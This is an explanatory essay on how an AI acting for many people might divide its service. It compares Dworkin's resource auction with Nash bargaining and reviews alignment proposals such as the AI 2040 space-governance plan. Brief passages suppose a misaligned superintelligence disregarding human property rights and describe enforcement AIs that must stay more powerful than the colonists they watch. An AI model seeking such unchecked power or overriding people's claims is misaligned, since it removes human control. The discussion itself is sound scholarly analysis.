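# Equal resources or bargained utilities: two standards for sharing an AI's service among people who disagree

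## Why would an AI need a rule for sharing, and which two rules are on offer?

Value aggregation is the problem of turning several people's differing preferences into one course of action. Parliaments, families and executors of wills face it, and so does any AI system that acts for more than one person. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) note that self-driving cars and lending algorithms already have to settle conflicts between people's interests, and they expect more such cases as AI takes on more social functions.

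The stakes rise with superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every kind of intellectual work. If such a system came to run most of the world's industry, or to settle other solar systems, its instructions would have to specify how much each person's values shape what it builds. If they didn't, the system would still favor some values over others, probably those of the people in control of it.

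Political philosophy and game theory each offer a rule. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for equality of resources, the view that a society treats people as equals when it devotes equal shares of resources to their lives. The mathematician John Nash asked in 1950 what bargain two rational people would strike, given what each wants and what each would get without a deal. People who think about powerful AI have used both ideas, sometimes together.

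### Two people and one system

Suppose Mira and Tom share an AI system that can do ten hours of work a day. Mira wants it to look for a treatment for a rare disease. Tom wants it to write operas. Neither cares about the other's project, and every hour the system spends on one leaves less time for the other.

A utility function represents one person's preferences, including those between gambles, as numbers. Mira's utility is 0 for a day on which the system does nothing for her and 1 for a day on which she has all ten hours. Gambles fix the numbers in between. If Mira finds 2.5 hours for certain exactly as good as an even chance of ten hours or none, her utility for 2.5 hours is 0.5. Tom finds five hours for certain exactly as good as that gamble, so his utility for five hours is 0.5. The table follows this pattern, with Mira's utility equal to the square root of her fraction of the day and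 Tom's equal to his fraction.

| Plan | Mira's hours | Tom's hours | Mira's utility | Tom's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for Mira | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Three quarters for Mira | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Three quarters for Tom | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Everything for Tom | 0 | 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Coin toss for the whole day | 10 or 0 | 0 or 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
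| No agreement | 2 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The zero and the unit of these numbers are arbitrary. Someone could score Tom's outcomes from 0 to 100 or from −40 to 60, and the new numbers would predict his choices just as well. If $u$ represents Tom's preferences, then so does $au + b$, for any positive $a$ and any $b$. Temperature scales are arbitrary in the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but they measure the same temperatures.

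The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that some available plan would give Mira and Tom. On a graph with her utility along the bottom and his up the side, it fills a region whose outer edge bulges away from the corner. Outcomes on that edge are Pareto efficient, which means no available alternative would make one person better off without making the other worse off. The coin toss lies inside the edge, because giving Tom three quarters of the day would keep Mira at 0.50 and raise Tom from 0.50 to 0.75. But efficiency alone does not determine how to share, because giving Tom the whole day is also efficient.

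The last row of the table shows the disagreement point, which is the utilities people get if they reach no agreement. Here Mira and Tom would each fall back on an older system that does as much in a day as the new one does in two hours. If the operator would instead switch everything off, the disagreement point would be zero for both. People dispute which fallback should count, and the choice can change the outcome.

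Most of the later trouble comes from interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that one person gains or has more utility than another. In moving from the even split to the plan that favours Tom, Mira loses 0.21 and Tom gains 0.25. This doesn't show that Tom gains more than Mira loses, because it is just as legitimate to score Tom's outcomes from 0 to 0.5, which shrinks his gain to 0.125. Comparing their utilities requires something beyond their two separate utility functions, such as evidence about how the two people feel, or a moral decision to treat certain conditions as equally good for both.

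### What each standard does with the ten hours

The resource standard gives each person an equal claim on whatever the system works with, such as hours, energy, land or matter, and lets people trade their claims. Mira and Tom each get five hours a day. If Tom has a premiere on Saturday, he can borrow Mira's hours this week and repay them next week, on terms they both accept. The person who sets up the division counts hours without considering how much an hour benefits either of them. When there are many people and many kinds of goods, the usual refinement is an equal-income market, where everyone has the same budget and buys at prices that make demand equal supply.

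Under the bargaining standard, which works on utilities, the system applies a formula to the feasible set and the disagreement point to pick a compromise. The Nash solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of people's gains over the disagreement point. For Mira and Tom, it gives her about 4.7 hours and him about 5.3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed as a rival, is the best feasible outcome at which everyone gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Neither formula uses hours, so both can cover outcomes that nobody owns, such as the survival of a species or the wording of a law.

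### Proposals that divide resources

The simplest resource proposal in discussions of AI alignment is to divide the universe into equal parts and have an AI optimise each part for one person's preferences. The parts would then trade with one another, because people care about what happens outside their own part. If Mira dislikes what happens in Tom's region, something from her region can be traded for a change in his. The proposal was meant as a lower bound on how well the best way of combining human values should do. Even this would greatly improve on the present if people's values had little in common.

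The proposal divides matter and space, apparently once and for all, among the people alive at the time. It leaves open what happens if people later merge into larger minds, which would blur the line between one owner and the next, and how to treat someone whose main wish is that others should suffer. Such a person could be worse off after an equal division, since the intended victims would now have well-protected lives.

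A second proposal, also a lower bound, would guarantee everyone a private utopia, a world that the AI builds to that person's taste and keeps as isolated from other worlds as they like. People who want the same utopia can share one. The AI may populate a world with new people for its owner's sake, but it may not simulate existing people without their consent.

This looks like a division of territory, yet the procedure behind it is a bargain in two rounds. The first round removes people's wishes about how others live. Write $x_i$ for the experiences of person $i$, $x_{-i}$ for everyone else's experiences, and $y$ for the facts that nobody experiences directly. The AI replaces each utility function $u_i$ with

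$$(D_i u_i)(x_i, x_{-i}, y) = \max_{x'} u_i(x_i, x', y).$$

The altered function scores every outcome as if everyone else's experiences were already exactly what person $i$ would like them to be. If Tom wants Mira to sit through his operas, that wish has no effect, because it counts as satisfied in every outcome. The AI then finds a bargain between the altered functions. The disagreement point is everyone's death, on the assumption that people who fail to build a well-aligned AI will get a lethal one.

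In the second round, the AI brings back the original utility functions. It scores the first bargain by each person's real preferences, and these scores become the new disagreement point. People can then make exchanges from there. If two people's utopias each contain something that the owner hardly values and the other person cannot bear, the second bargain removes both things.

Only people alive when the AI starts up take part. Those who come later matter as much as the participants want them to. The design's proponent acknowledges that it has gaps. A few participants might have preferences so extreme that hardly any agreement is possible. The AI would then have to discount or exclude them, and it is unclear what test it should use. People also have reason to misreport what they want. One suggested remedy is to give each person an AI lawyer that bargains for them, so that nobody gains by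 lying to their own lawyer, but the lawyers might then lie to one another. Someone's ideal life might also contain a detailed copy of another person suffering, which makes it hard to say whose experience is whose.

Another, more political argument for equal shares is that people could easily agree to them. One equal share per living human is a strong candidate for a Schelling point, an option that people converge on because it stands out (named after the economist Thomas Schelling). On this argument, any reasonable allocation is so much better than a fight over who controls superintelligence that the details are not worth arguing about. Every refinement gives people something new to dispute, and while they do, each side has a reason to race to build superintelligence first. A simple principle is also easier to check, since an auditor can read the AI's instructions and see whether they follow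 it.

Critics reply that equal shares are politically implausible. They expect a handful of powerful people, some of them speaking for nations, to negotiate an improvised split. Governments rarely hold referendums, and they hold none on whether to fire nuclear weapons. One critic adds that liberal governments shared power with their citizens because the citizens' work was valuable, which may no longer be true once machines do the work. Defenders answer that a nuclear launch allows no time for a vote, whereas people could take as long as they need to choose an AI's values, and that direct democracies do exist.

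This defence supports only equal influence per person, so it supports equally weighted bargaining about as well as equally sized estates. It also doesn't show that humans are the right group. Some people would include any being with a mind broadly like ours, and they accept that this is somewhat less simple.

The most detailed resource plan appeared in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this course but doesn't predict that anyone will take it. An epilogue and a supplement called the Space Governance Plan cover what happens to the rest of the universe. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team took this material out of the main story because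 it worried that policymakers in Washington would recoil from a discussion of how to auction galaxies.

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critical reply, says the plan distributes claims on space resources broadly and then lets people sell them, including for assets on Earth. The supplement discusses a possible waiting period before anyone may sell, though it acknowledges this would be somewhat paternalistic. It also considers releasing the resources in stages: a tenth now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium and so on. In the epilogue, a tenth of resources goes to people who behaved altruistically, and universal rights limit what owners may do with their holdings.

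Guaranteeing everyone an equal share is partly meant to improve how people behave before the division. If people expect bargaining power to decide who gets the universe, they will spend the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems, competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. Guaranteed shares give them less reason to compete. The shares could still become unequal through trade. In the epilogue, some people buy up others' galaxies, and *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that trade would turn today's wealth into permanent cosmic holdings. The plan also leaves some of its hardest definitions, including the exact bounds of a ban on torture, to future advanced AI.

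*AI 2040* relies on bargaining as well as ownership. *Introducing Plan A* expects an earlier stage in which each country either gives its AIs its own values or lets companies and individuals choose the values. The AIs then settle the remaining conflicts by bargaining with each other.

### Proposals that bargain over values

Deep democracy, which its advocates defended in online debate in 2025, relies mainly on bargaining. The AI asks people how strongly they favour different outcomes, gives everyone's answers equal weight and looks for the best compromise by a standard like the Nash solution. In a simplified version, each person rates every outcome from 1 to 10, and the AI picks the outcome with the highest product of ratings. The full Nash solution multiplies people's gains over the disagreement point, which is what they would get without a deal, and considers only outcomes that leave nobody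 worse off than that.

In the standard example, 1% of people care about the suffering of wild animals, 49% want to spread nature across the stars, and the other half care about neither. In a straight contest between the first two groups, the 1% would lose everything. By bargaining, the two groups can reach an arrangement they both prefer to a fight, such as spreading ecosystems that contain no sentient animals, or ecosystems in which someone looks after the animals' welfare. Advocates also describe bargaining as an idealised market, in which the 1% pay the 49% a price that both think fair. There is no mutual gain only when two groups want exactly opposite things, and even then a small minority shifts the result a little.

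For bargaining to work well, people should negotiate over all their values at once. Someone who cares intensely about wild animals might not care at all about hedonium, a hypothetical form of matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Someone else might have the reverse priorities. If they negotiated the two issues separately, each would get only half of what they want on the issue they care about. In a single negotiation, each can concede the issue that matters little to them, so that the future has plenty of hedonium and no suffering wild animals.

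Under deep democracy, people share influence over the whole future instead of each receiving a separate part of it, and each person counts equally. Its advocates grant that it is not neutral, since someone sure that their values are right would do better, by those values, to impose them. The case for it is that most people would prefer a good compromise to the risk of conflict or of a dictator they oppose. Its main advocate had no settled view of the right disagreement point, and expected that with very many people and issues, the AI would have to give up some of the theory's guarantees to make the calculation manageable.

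Resource-rational contractualism, the framework of Levine and colleagues, starts from that practical difficulty. Contractualist moral theories derive what is right from what people would agree to under suitable conditions. An agreement here must leave each party better off in expectation than their best outside option and involve no deception, manipulation or coercion. Ideal negotiators with perfect information and unlimited time could work out the best such agreement. People and AI systems have neither, so the AI should approximate that agreement with the least resource-intensive method that is accurate enough for the case.

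The methods vary in how closely they imitate a real negotiation and how much effort they take. The most demanding is for the people concerned to meet and talk. With less effort, the AI can model each person and simulate the negotiation, or ask what would happen if everyone followed a proposed rule. The easiest method is to reuse the result of an earlier bargain. With Mira and Tom, the AI could call a meeting, predict what they would settle on, or apply a house rule that whoever has a deadline goes first. People can bargain over a single decision, a rule for many similar decisions, or welfare trade-off ratios, which are the weights that each will give to the others' welfare from then on.

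To choose among these methods, Levine and colleagues offer a formula that takes the Nash solution as one way of defining the ideal. Let $\Delta u_i(x_m)$ be the gain to person $i$, relative to a baseline without cooperation, from the arrangement $x_m$ that method $m$ produces, and let $C(m, x_m)$ be the cost of using the method. The AI picks the method that achieves

$$\max_{m} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right].$$

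The AI uses the expected product of people's gains because it is unsure what they want. A full simulation is worth running when what the AI learns raises that expected product by more than spending resources on the simulation lowers it. This is seldom true for a routine request, so a stored rule is enough.

Everyone whom a decision may affect counts as a party, so the group changes from case to case. Levine and colleagues do not specify the baseline without cooperation, or the unit in which to subtract computing time from a product of utilities. The missing unit matters because doubling the numbers on Tom's scale leaves the best arrangement unchanged but doubles the product, which can make a method that uses a lot of computing time look worthwhile when it did not before. They also leave the definition of mutual benefit open. The aim could instead be principles that nobody could reasonably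 reject, the greatest total benefit, or shared standards that don't involve measuring well-being. When the AI relies on stored weights, they suggest that giving everyone's welfare the same weight might be a reasonable default, which would require the AI to compare welfare between people.

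## How does equality of resources work?

Mira and Tom each got five identical hours, so their shares were clearly equal. Most divisions involve different kinds of things, so someone has to decide, for example, how much forest is equal to a stretch of beach. In the second part of his 1981 essay *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin proposed solving this problem with an imaginary auction.

### The island auction

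Dworkin imagines a shipwreck that strands a group of people on an uninhabited island, with no rescue likely for years. They agree that nobody has a prior claim to anything and that they should divide everything equally. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought people could simply take unowned land if they left enough, and as good, for others. A Pomona College lecturer's notes on Dworkin's essay point out that Dworkin doesn't assume there will be enough for everyone.

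The castaways use the envy test to tell whether a division is equal. *The Slavery of the Not So Talented* (Brown 2010) quotes Dworkin's version, in which a division is not equal if, once it is complete, anyone would prefer someone else's bundle to their own. Envy here means only this preference, so a castaway can resent her neighbour's cheerfulness without making the division unequal, as long as she wouldn't swap bundles with him.

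Giving everyone the same amount of everything is impossible with some goods, and it can treat people badly even when it is possible. Five cows can't be divided equally among nine people, so somebody without a cow will probably envy somebody with one. Identical bundles pass the envy test, since nobody can prefer someone else's bundle when it is the same as their own. But Dworkin imagines that the person in charge turns everything on the island into plovers' eggs and old claret, and gives everyone the same amount of each. Someone who hates both would have good reason to complain that a different mix would have suited them better.

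In the auction, each castaway gets the same number of clamshells, which nobody wants for their own sake. The auctioneer lists every item on the island as a separate lot, and anyone may ask to split a lot, for instance to bid on part of a field. The auctioneer then announces a price for each lot, raising it if several people want the lot and lowering it if nobody does. This continues until every lot has exactly one buyer. Even then, people may change their bids or propose different lots, so the auction ends only when nobody wants another round.

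Suppose three castaways have 100 shells each, and the island has ten beach plots and ten forest plots, which people can buy in fractions. Two castaways want only beach and the third wants only forest. If the auctioneer starts at 15 shells per plot, the two beach lovers together try to buy more beach than there is, while the forest lover can't afford all the forest.

| Price of a beach plot | Price of a forest plot | Beach plots people want (of 10) | Forest plots people want (of 10) |
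|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 18 | 12 | 11.1 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Every plot sells when beach plots cost 20 shells each and forest plots cost 10. Each beach lover gets five beach plots, and the forest lover gets ten forest plots. All three do better than under an identical split, which would have given each person three and a third plots of the kind they want and the same amount of land they have no use for.

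Nobody envies anyone else's bundle. The beach lovers have identical bundles and don't want forest, and the forest lover doesn't want beach. This would be true even if their tastes overlapped, because everyone had 100 shells and every bundle cost 100 shells, so anyone who preferred a neighbour's bundle could have bought one like it.

The forest lover has twice as many plots as either of the others. Dworkin still regards the shares as equal because, as Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* put it, the value of a share should reflect opportunity cost, the cost of denying those resources to others. Each plot that one beach lover takes is one the other would have paid 20 shells for. In the same way, a tiny apartment in Manhattan can be equal to a large ranch in Wyoming if enough people want to live in Manhattan.

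If a fourth castaway arrives with 100 shells and wants only forest, the price of forest doubles and the first forest lover's holding falls from ten plots to five. That person's wants haven't changed, but taking forest now deprives someone else of it. (The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that such prices are a matter of luck.) Dworkin preferred dividing resources this way to making everyone equally satisfied, because equal satisfaction would base each person's share on their own wants and ignore what others have to give up.

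The example with three people fits his idea imperfectly. Nobody else wants the forest, so the others lose nothing when the forest lover gets ten plots. Forest has a price only because the forest lover has nothing else to spend shells on. Prices measure others' losses better when many people compete for each kind of good.

### What equal budgets guarantee

Economists had been working on similar ideas for over a decade. In 1967 Duncan Foley defined an equitable allocation as one in which nobody envies anybody else. According to Biswas's *Distributive Justice and Allocation by the Market*, the definition appealed to economists because it avoided the problems of measuring utility and comparing it between people. In 1974 Hal Varian connected it with the equal-income market.

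No one in this market envies anyone else's bundle. Everyone has the same budget $B$ and faces the same list of prices $p$. Each person $i$ buys the bundle $x_i$ that they like best among all those that cost at most $B$. Person $j$'s bundle $x_j$ also costs at most $B$, so $i$ could have bought it and therefore doesn't prefer it to $x_i$.

The outcome is also Pareto efficient. Suppose someone proposes another division, $y$, that makes one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains could not have afforded their new bundle, or they would have bought it, so it costs more than $B$. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least $B$. If it cost less, they could have bought it with something extra and done better than they did. Adding up over all $n$ people gives

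$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p \cdot y_i > nB.$$

But at these prices everything on the island is worth only $nB$ shells (300 in the example), so there aren't enough goods to carry out the proposal. Everyone also does at least as well as under an identical split, because an equal share of everything costs exactly $B$ shells and they could have bought it.

To prove that no one envies another person's bundle, economists need to assume little more than that budgets are equal and that people judge a division by their own bundle. To prove efficiency, they must also assume that people can always use a little more of something. They need stronger assumptions to prove that market-clearing prices exist.

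The usual proof that some set of prices will match supply and demand assumes that goods are divisible. If two castaways with 100 shells each want the island's only hut above everything else, both can pay any price up to 100, so no price leaves exactly one buyer. They could get round this by selling separate weeks in the hut, or lottery tickets for it. The proof also assumes convex preferences, which means that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. Someone who wants a large farm or a fishing fleet, and has little use for half of each, might move all their shells from one to the other when a price changes slightly. Supply and demand may then never match. This matters less in a large population, because one person's switch hardly changes total demand.

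Under some further conditions on preferences, the equal-income market gives the same division as the Nash solution.

### How much depends on the auction?

Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, argues that Dworkin misunderstood how the auction works. Heath sees no conceptual connection between the auction and the envy test, and thinks Dworkin underestimated how idealised the conditions have to be. On this view, equality creates no presumption in favour of markets, and people can believe in equal resources without sharing Dworkin's commitment to markets.

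Heath is right about the logic, since someone who knew what the three castaways wanted could hand out the plots directly and produce the same division without prices. The auction also prevents envy only because the budgets are equal. If one beach lover had 150 shells and the other 50, beach would still sell for 20 shells a plot, but they would get 7.5 and 2.5 plots, and the poorer one would envy the richer.

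A division can also be efficient and free of envy when the budgets needed to buy it are far from equal. Suppose Ana values a beach plot twice as much as a forest plot, Ben values forest twice as much as beach, and they share ten plots of each. With equal budgets, Ana buys all the beach and Ben all the forest. If an official instead gives Ana all the beach and two forest plots, Ben gets the other eight. Counting a forest plot as 2 and a beach plot as 1, Ben values his own land at 16 and Ana's at 14, so he doesn't envy her. No exchange would benefit them both, so the division is efficient. But Ana would choose to buy both kinds of land only if beach cost twice as much as forest. If a forest plot costs 1 and a beach plot 2, her land costs 22 and Ben's costs 8.

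So a division can pass the envy test while one person's share is worth almost three times another's. Unlike the envy test, the auction measures the size of each share, which gives Dworkin a reason to keep both. The gap shrinks as the population grows. Varian and others showed that in a very large population whose tastes vary gradually from one person to the next, the efficient divisions without envy are the ones the equal-income market produces. With enough people whose tastes lie between Ana's and Ben's, someone would envy Ana.

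Heath's point about idealisation matters most in small groups, where one person's bids can move the prices. Suppose the forest lover would also like some beach, though much less than forest. If they bid honestly, with beach at 20 shells a plot and forest at 10, they would spend everything on forest. But if they know that nobody else wants forest, they can offer a single shell for all ten plots and spend the other 99 on beach. The price of beach rises to 29.9. The forest lover keeps all the forest and also gets 3.3 beach plots, while each beach lover drops from five plots to 3.3. The division still passes the envy test, since each beach lover has slightly more beach than the forest lover, but the forest lover has gained at their expense by hiding how much the forest was worth.

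An AI that already knew everyone's preferences could calculate the equal-income outcome, so people would have no need to haggle and no chance to bluff. It still couldn't divide an indivisible good such as a hut. If the outcome can be calculated without a market, that also supports Heath's claim that markets deserve no special standing, because on this account their main advantage is that bidding reveals what people want.

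### Why an equal start is not enough

After the auction, one castaway's crops may fail while another's thrive, or a musician's lute may break. Before long, somebody would rather have another person's bundle. Dworkin rejected the view that the outcome is still fair because everyone began with equal resources and nobody stole or cheated. He called this a starting-gate theory.

Dworkin objected that it combines two incompatible principles, requiring equality on the day of the landing and then letting people keep whatever they gain by skill and luck. If skill and luck can justify someone's holdings later, it is unclear why the fastest runner shouldn't have kept whatever land he reached first. If equality ruled that out, it is unclear why it should stop mattering a day later. He thought the combination made sense in a game like Monopoly, where players start level so that luck and skill can decide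 the winner, but not as a theory of justice.

Dworkin didn't want the castaways to level their holdings every year. Brown explains that the envy test covers both people's resources and what they do to get them. If a woman works long days and ends up with a larger farm, the difference fails the test only if her neighbour would want both the farm and the long days. Differences that come from choices about work can therefore remain. For differences that come from bad luck or lack of talent, Dworkin proposed hypothetical insurance, which bases compensation on the cover people would have bought if they had faced equal risks.

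The castaways could instead auction talents along with the land. Dworkin's example is Adrian, who could grow enormous harvests. Others would bid heavily for the right to his labour, so he would have to spend most of his shells to keep control of his own time. If he used that time to write mediocre poetry, he would have little to show for the shells he spent. He would envy Claude, who farms badly and could keep control of his time for far fewer shells. Dworkin called this the slavery of the talented and kept talents out of the auction.

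Economists ran into the same difficulty. Biswas describes Robert and Mary, who own nothing but can both work. Robert produces more per hour and earns more, and Mary envies him. A transfer from Robert to Mary can't always solve this. Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler showed in 1974 that when people differ in productivity, there may be no efficient division without envy. Varian suggested counting Mary's envy only if she is willing to work enough to produce as much as Robert. Biswas replies that this might take her 22 hours a day, and that her refusal would hardly show that she deserves to be poor.

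Biswas instead uses equal pay as a benchmark. Suppose Robert produces 20 units an hour, Mary produces 10, and they have the same preferences. A tax on Robert and a subsidy for Mary could give them both 15 an hour. If each then works eight hours, each takes home 120, and 40 units go from Robert to Mary. Biswas would announce the transfer of 40 in advance and let each of them earn their own wage. Both can still work eight hours and take home 120, but they end up better off than under equal pay because Robert can work longer at 20 an hour and Mary can work less, since she gives up 10 for each hour off instead of 15. However, whoever sets the transfer has to know how productive they are and how much they would choose to work.

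### Selling shares of space

The dispute over *AI 2040* is also about whether an equal start is enough, because people in the scenario may sell their claims on space to those who were already rich.

Dworkin's castaways all had the same number of clamshells and nothing else to bid with, whereas people in *AI 2040* would receive their claims on top of very unequal wealth. Their total holdings would fail the envy test before anyone sold anything, because a cleaner with a galaxy would prefer the bundle of a billionaire with a galaxy. If the cleaner then sold the galaxy to the billionaire, both would presumably gain in their own judgment, but the cleaner would still rather be in the billionaire's position. A ban on sales would keep the inequality from spreading into space but would not remove it.

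One critic of the epilogue argues that owning more galaxies could mean living longer. Extra luxuries matter less and less to people who already have plenty, but if people's minds run on computers, more usable energy gives them more years of experience. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so the owner of a single galaxy would live for an extremely long time, but only about a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand. The critic also thinks that tradable claims undermine the scenario's aim of discouraging a scramble for position. If money will buy galaxies, people have a reason to make as much as they can before superintelligence arrives, and to resist safety measures that would delay their profits.

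The critic's precedent is privatisation in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. The government gave citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. The comparison is only partly apt, because some of that concentration came from a separate scheme in the mid-1990s, through which a few bankers acquired stakes in large oil and metals companies for very little. Many Russians also sold because they urgently needed cash. People in *AI 2040* would be under less pressure to sell, since *Introducing Plan A* describes a citizen's dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. But they would probably have even less idea than the Russians of what their claims were worth.

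A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, doubts that many people would sell their shares. Each person would own something like a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and there may not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell that. Even if only a small minority sold, a few buyers could end up with far more than everyone else. If 5% of eight billion people sold to a thousand buyers, each buyer would have about 400,000 times as much as someone who kept a single share.

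The same commenter is unhappy about how people would use the shares they kept, since many owners would be religious fundamentalists or other fanatics. A defender of broad shares replies that the likely alternative is an all-out struggle over whose values control the future. He compares equal shares to the religious toleration that followed centuries of religious war, and he expects dogmatic settlers to change their beliefs over thousands of years. The commenter's side answers that people could prevent that change by instructing their AIs to keep them faithful.

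The critic of the epilogue would make the shares inalienable, so owners could not sell them, borrow against them or lease them out for a thousand years. Precedents include bans on organ sales, trusts that stop beneficiaries from signing away their income, and American rules against transferring Social Security benefits. The obvious objection is that this blocks trades that would benefit both sides. The critic replies that the law already forbids people to sell themselves into slavery, and that nearly everyone would find some use for their resources, if only by having them mined and the output sent home.

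The objection is still serious, because much of the appeal of equal resources comes from trade. If the three castaways received identical bundles and couldn't trade, each would be stuck with three and a third plots of each kind. A narrower rule would let people swap space resources for each other but not for wealth from Earth, much as the clamshells can buy only land on the island. People would look for ways around the rule, such as giving up a galaxy in return for a secret payment on Earth, so it would need to be enforced.

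Another option, considered in the *AI 2040* supplement, is to allocate space in stages. The critic suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light-years first, then each further shell of 1,000 light-years through some later contest or civic process. People could then correct mistakes between rounds. But early winners could use their gains to become more capable and win later rounds, so the organisers would have to adjust for this. Some go further and argue that large inequalities lead to even larger ones, because the rich can use their property to change the law in their favour.

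All these designs assume that people will still own things after superintelligence, which some people doubt. In their view, property rights last only as long as someone powerful enforces them, and a superintelligence that didn't share human goals would ignore them, much as the Spanish ignored Aztec claims to gold. They add that even a benevolent AI would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth it found when it took over. Others reply that AI may follow specifications written by companies and governments, which have a stake in the existing order, so money and ownership could carry over. The argument about benevolent AI is mainly an objection to preserving existing fortunes, since an AI that cared about everyone might well begin with equal shares.

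Distance makes enforcement harder, because news that someone had seized a galaxy could take millions of years to reach anyone able to respond. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research group Forethought, builds on a suggestion in the *AI 2040* supplement that every probe sent to another star should carry a superintelligent AI that stops its colony from taking others' resources. The AI would have to remain more powerful than anyone in the colony and watch for attempts to disable it. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that these AIs would enforce only a narrow code. Forethought also leaves open what mix of markets, democracy and AI advice should decide how people use the resources. Bargains between distant parties would need enforcement too, since each side would struggle to check whether the other was keeping its promises.

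### People who copy themselves

Equal shares per person also require a definition of a person. If people can copy their minds, or quickly raise descendants who share their values, they can multiply their claims. Allocating everything once, to a fixed list of people, removes the incentive to do this, but releasing resources in stages brings it back if each round uses a new headcount. One remedy is to count all copies of someone as a single claimant. This rule is clear for exact copies, but harder to apply for copies that have lived apart for a century, and harder still for descendants whom someone has deliberately shaped to share their views. Shaping them by force, though, might violate the universal rights in the scenario.

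Bargaining has the same problem. Suppose Mira and Tom both value the AI's hours in proportion to their number, and get nothing if they don't agree. The Nash solution maximises $m \times t$, where $m$ is the hours spent on Mira's project and $t$ the hours spent on Tom's. With ten hours to divide, each gets five. If Tom copies himself and the copy wants the same operas, both Toms gain $t$, so the AI maximises $m \times t^2$ and spends 6.7 hours on the operas and 3.3 on Mira's project. Equal shares for three claimants would give the two Toms the same advantage.

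## How does bargaining over utilities divide things?

The formula that gives two Toms more hours than one belongs to a general theory of bargaining. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reduced a negotiation to its feasible set, which includes whatever the parties could reach by lottery, and its disagreement point, leaving out details such as who speaks first or whether people are haggling over hours or tariffs. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that two disputes with the same feasible set and disagreement point must therefore end in the same utilities, however different they are physically. Some critics dislike this consequence.

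Nash asked what two highly rational people would expect from a negotiation if they were equally skilled and knew each other's tastes. An AI that applies his formula to people's values acts more like an arbitrator, so his assumptions also have to make sense as standards of fairness.

### Four axioms and one formula

Nash proposed conditions, or axioms, that any reasonable solution should meet. Efficiency rules out an outcome if another feasible outcome is better for both people, since rational people would be unlikely to settle for a deal they could both improve on. Symmetry requires that both people get the same if the problem looks the same from either side. Nash took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill, but an arbitrator might accept it because nothing in such a problem would justify favouring either person.

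Scale invariance means that the choice doesn't change when one person's utility numbers get a new zero or unit, which makes sense if the zero and unit are arbitrary. Nash built this condition into his definition of utility, so he numbered only the other three.

The most controversial axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If people would choose a deal from a large set of options, they should still choose it when some of the other options are removed. Nash argued that two people who consider a deal fair should be willing to promise not to pursue certain other deals, and such a promise has the same effect as removing them.

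Exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. With $S$ for the feasible set, $d_i$ for person $i$'s disagreement utility and $u_i$ for the utility they end up with, it picks the outcome that achieves

$$\max_{u \in S,\; u \ge d} \; (u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2).$$

Nash's example is a barter between Bill, who owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The product of their gains is largest when Bill hands over everything except the box and Jack hands over everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but each gain is measured on its owner's scale, so the numbers don't show that Bill did better. Multiplying all of Jack's numbers by ten would make every product ten times as large, so the same trade would still have the largest product. A rule that maximised the sum of the gains would favour Jack far more after the change.

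For the proof, we can set both disagreement utilities to zero and, by scale invariance, choose units so that the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). Every feasible outcome then lies on or below the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$. If one lay above it, people could agree on a lottery with a small chance of that outcome and a large chance of (1, 1). The lottery would raise the sum of the two utilities above 2 and, if the chance were small enough, would also raise their product above 1, which is supposed to be the maximum.

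The original set fits inside a larger, symmetric set that has that line as its outer edge. In this larger problem, (1, 1) is the only solution that satisfies efficiency and symmetry. Since (1, 1) is also available in the original problem, independence of irrelevant alternatives makes it the solution there too.

Kıbrıs adds that without the symmetry axiom, the others allow a family of weighted rules, which raise each person's gain to a power representing their bargaining strength. Two Toms who want the same operas have the same effect as one Tom whose gain is squared.

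The formula also has some support as a prediction. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two people take turns proposing how to split a pie that loses value with each refusal. Garrido-Merchán (2026) calculates in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the first proposer gets two-thirds if each refusal removes half the pie's value, 52.6% if it removes a tenth, and 50.25% if it removes a hundredth. As the loss from each refusal shrinks, the split approaches the Nash solution.

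### When the options change

Suppose again that Mira and Tom both value hours in proportion to their number and get nothing without a deal, so the Nash solution gives them five hours each. Now suppose Tom's project can't use more than five hours. Five each is still available, so by independence it is still the solution, even though Tom now gets all the hours he can use and Mira gets half of what she can use. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, quote an objection by the economist William Thomson, who asked why the compromise shouldn't move against the person whose options have shrunk.

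It isn't obvious that it should in this case. Tom has as good a claim on the system as before, and modest needs are an odd reason to give him less. But independence also has consequences when new options are added, and these are harder to defend.

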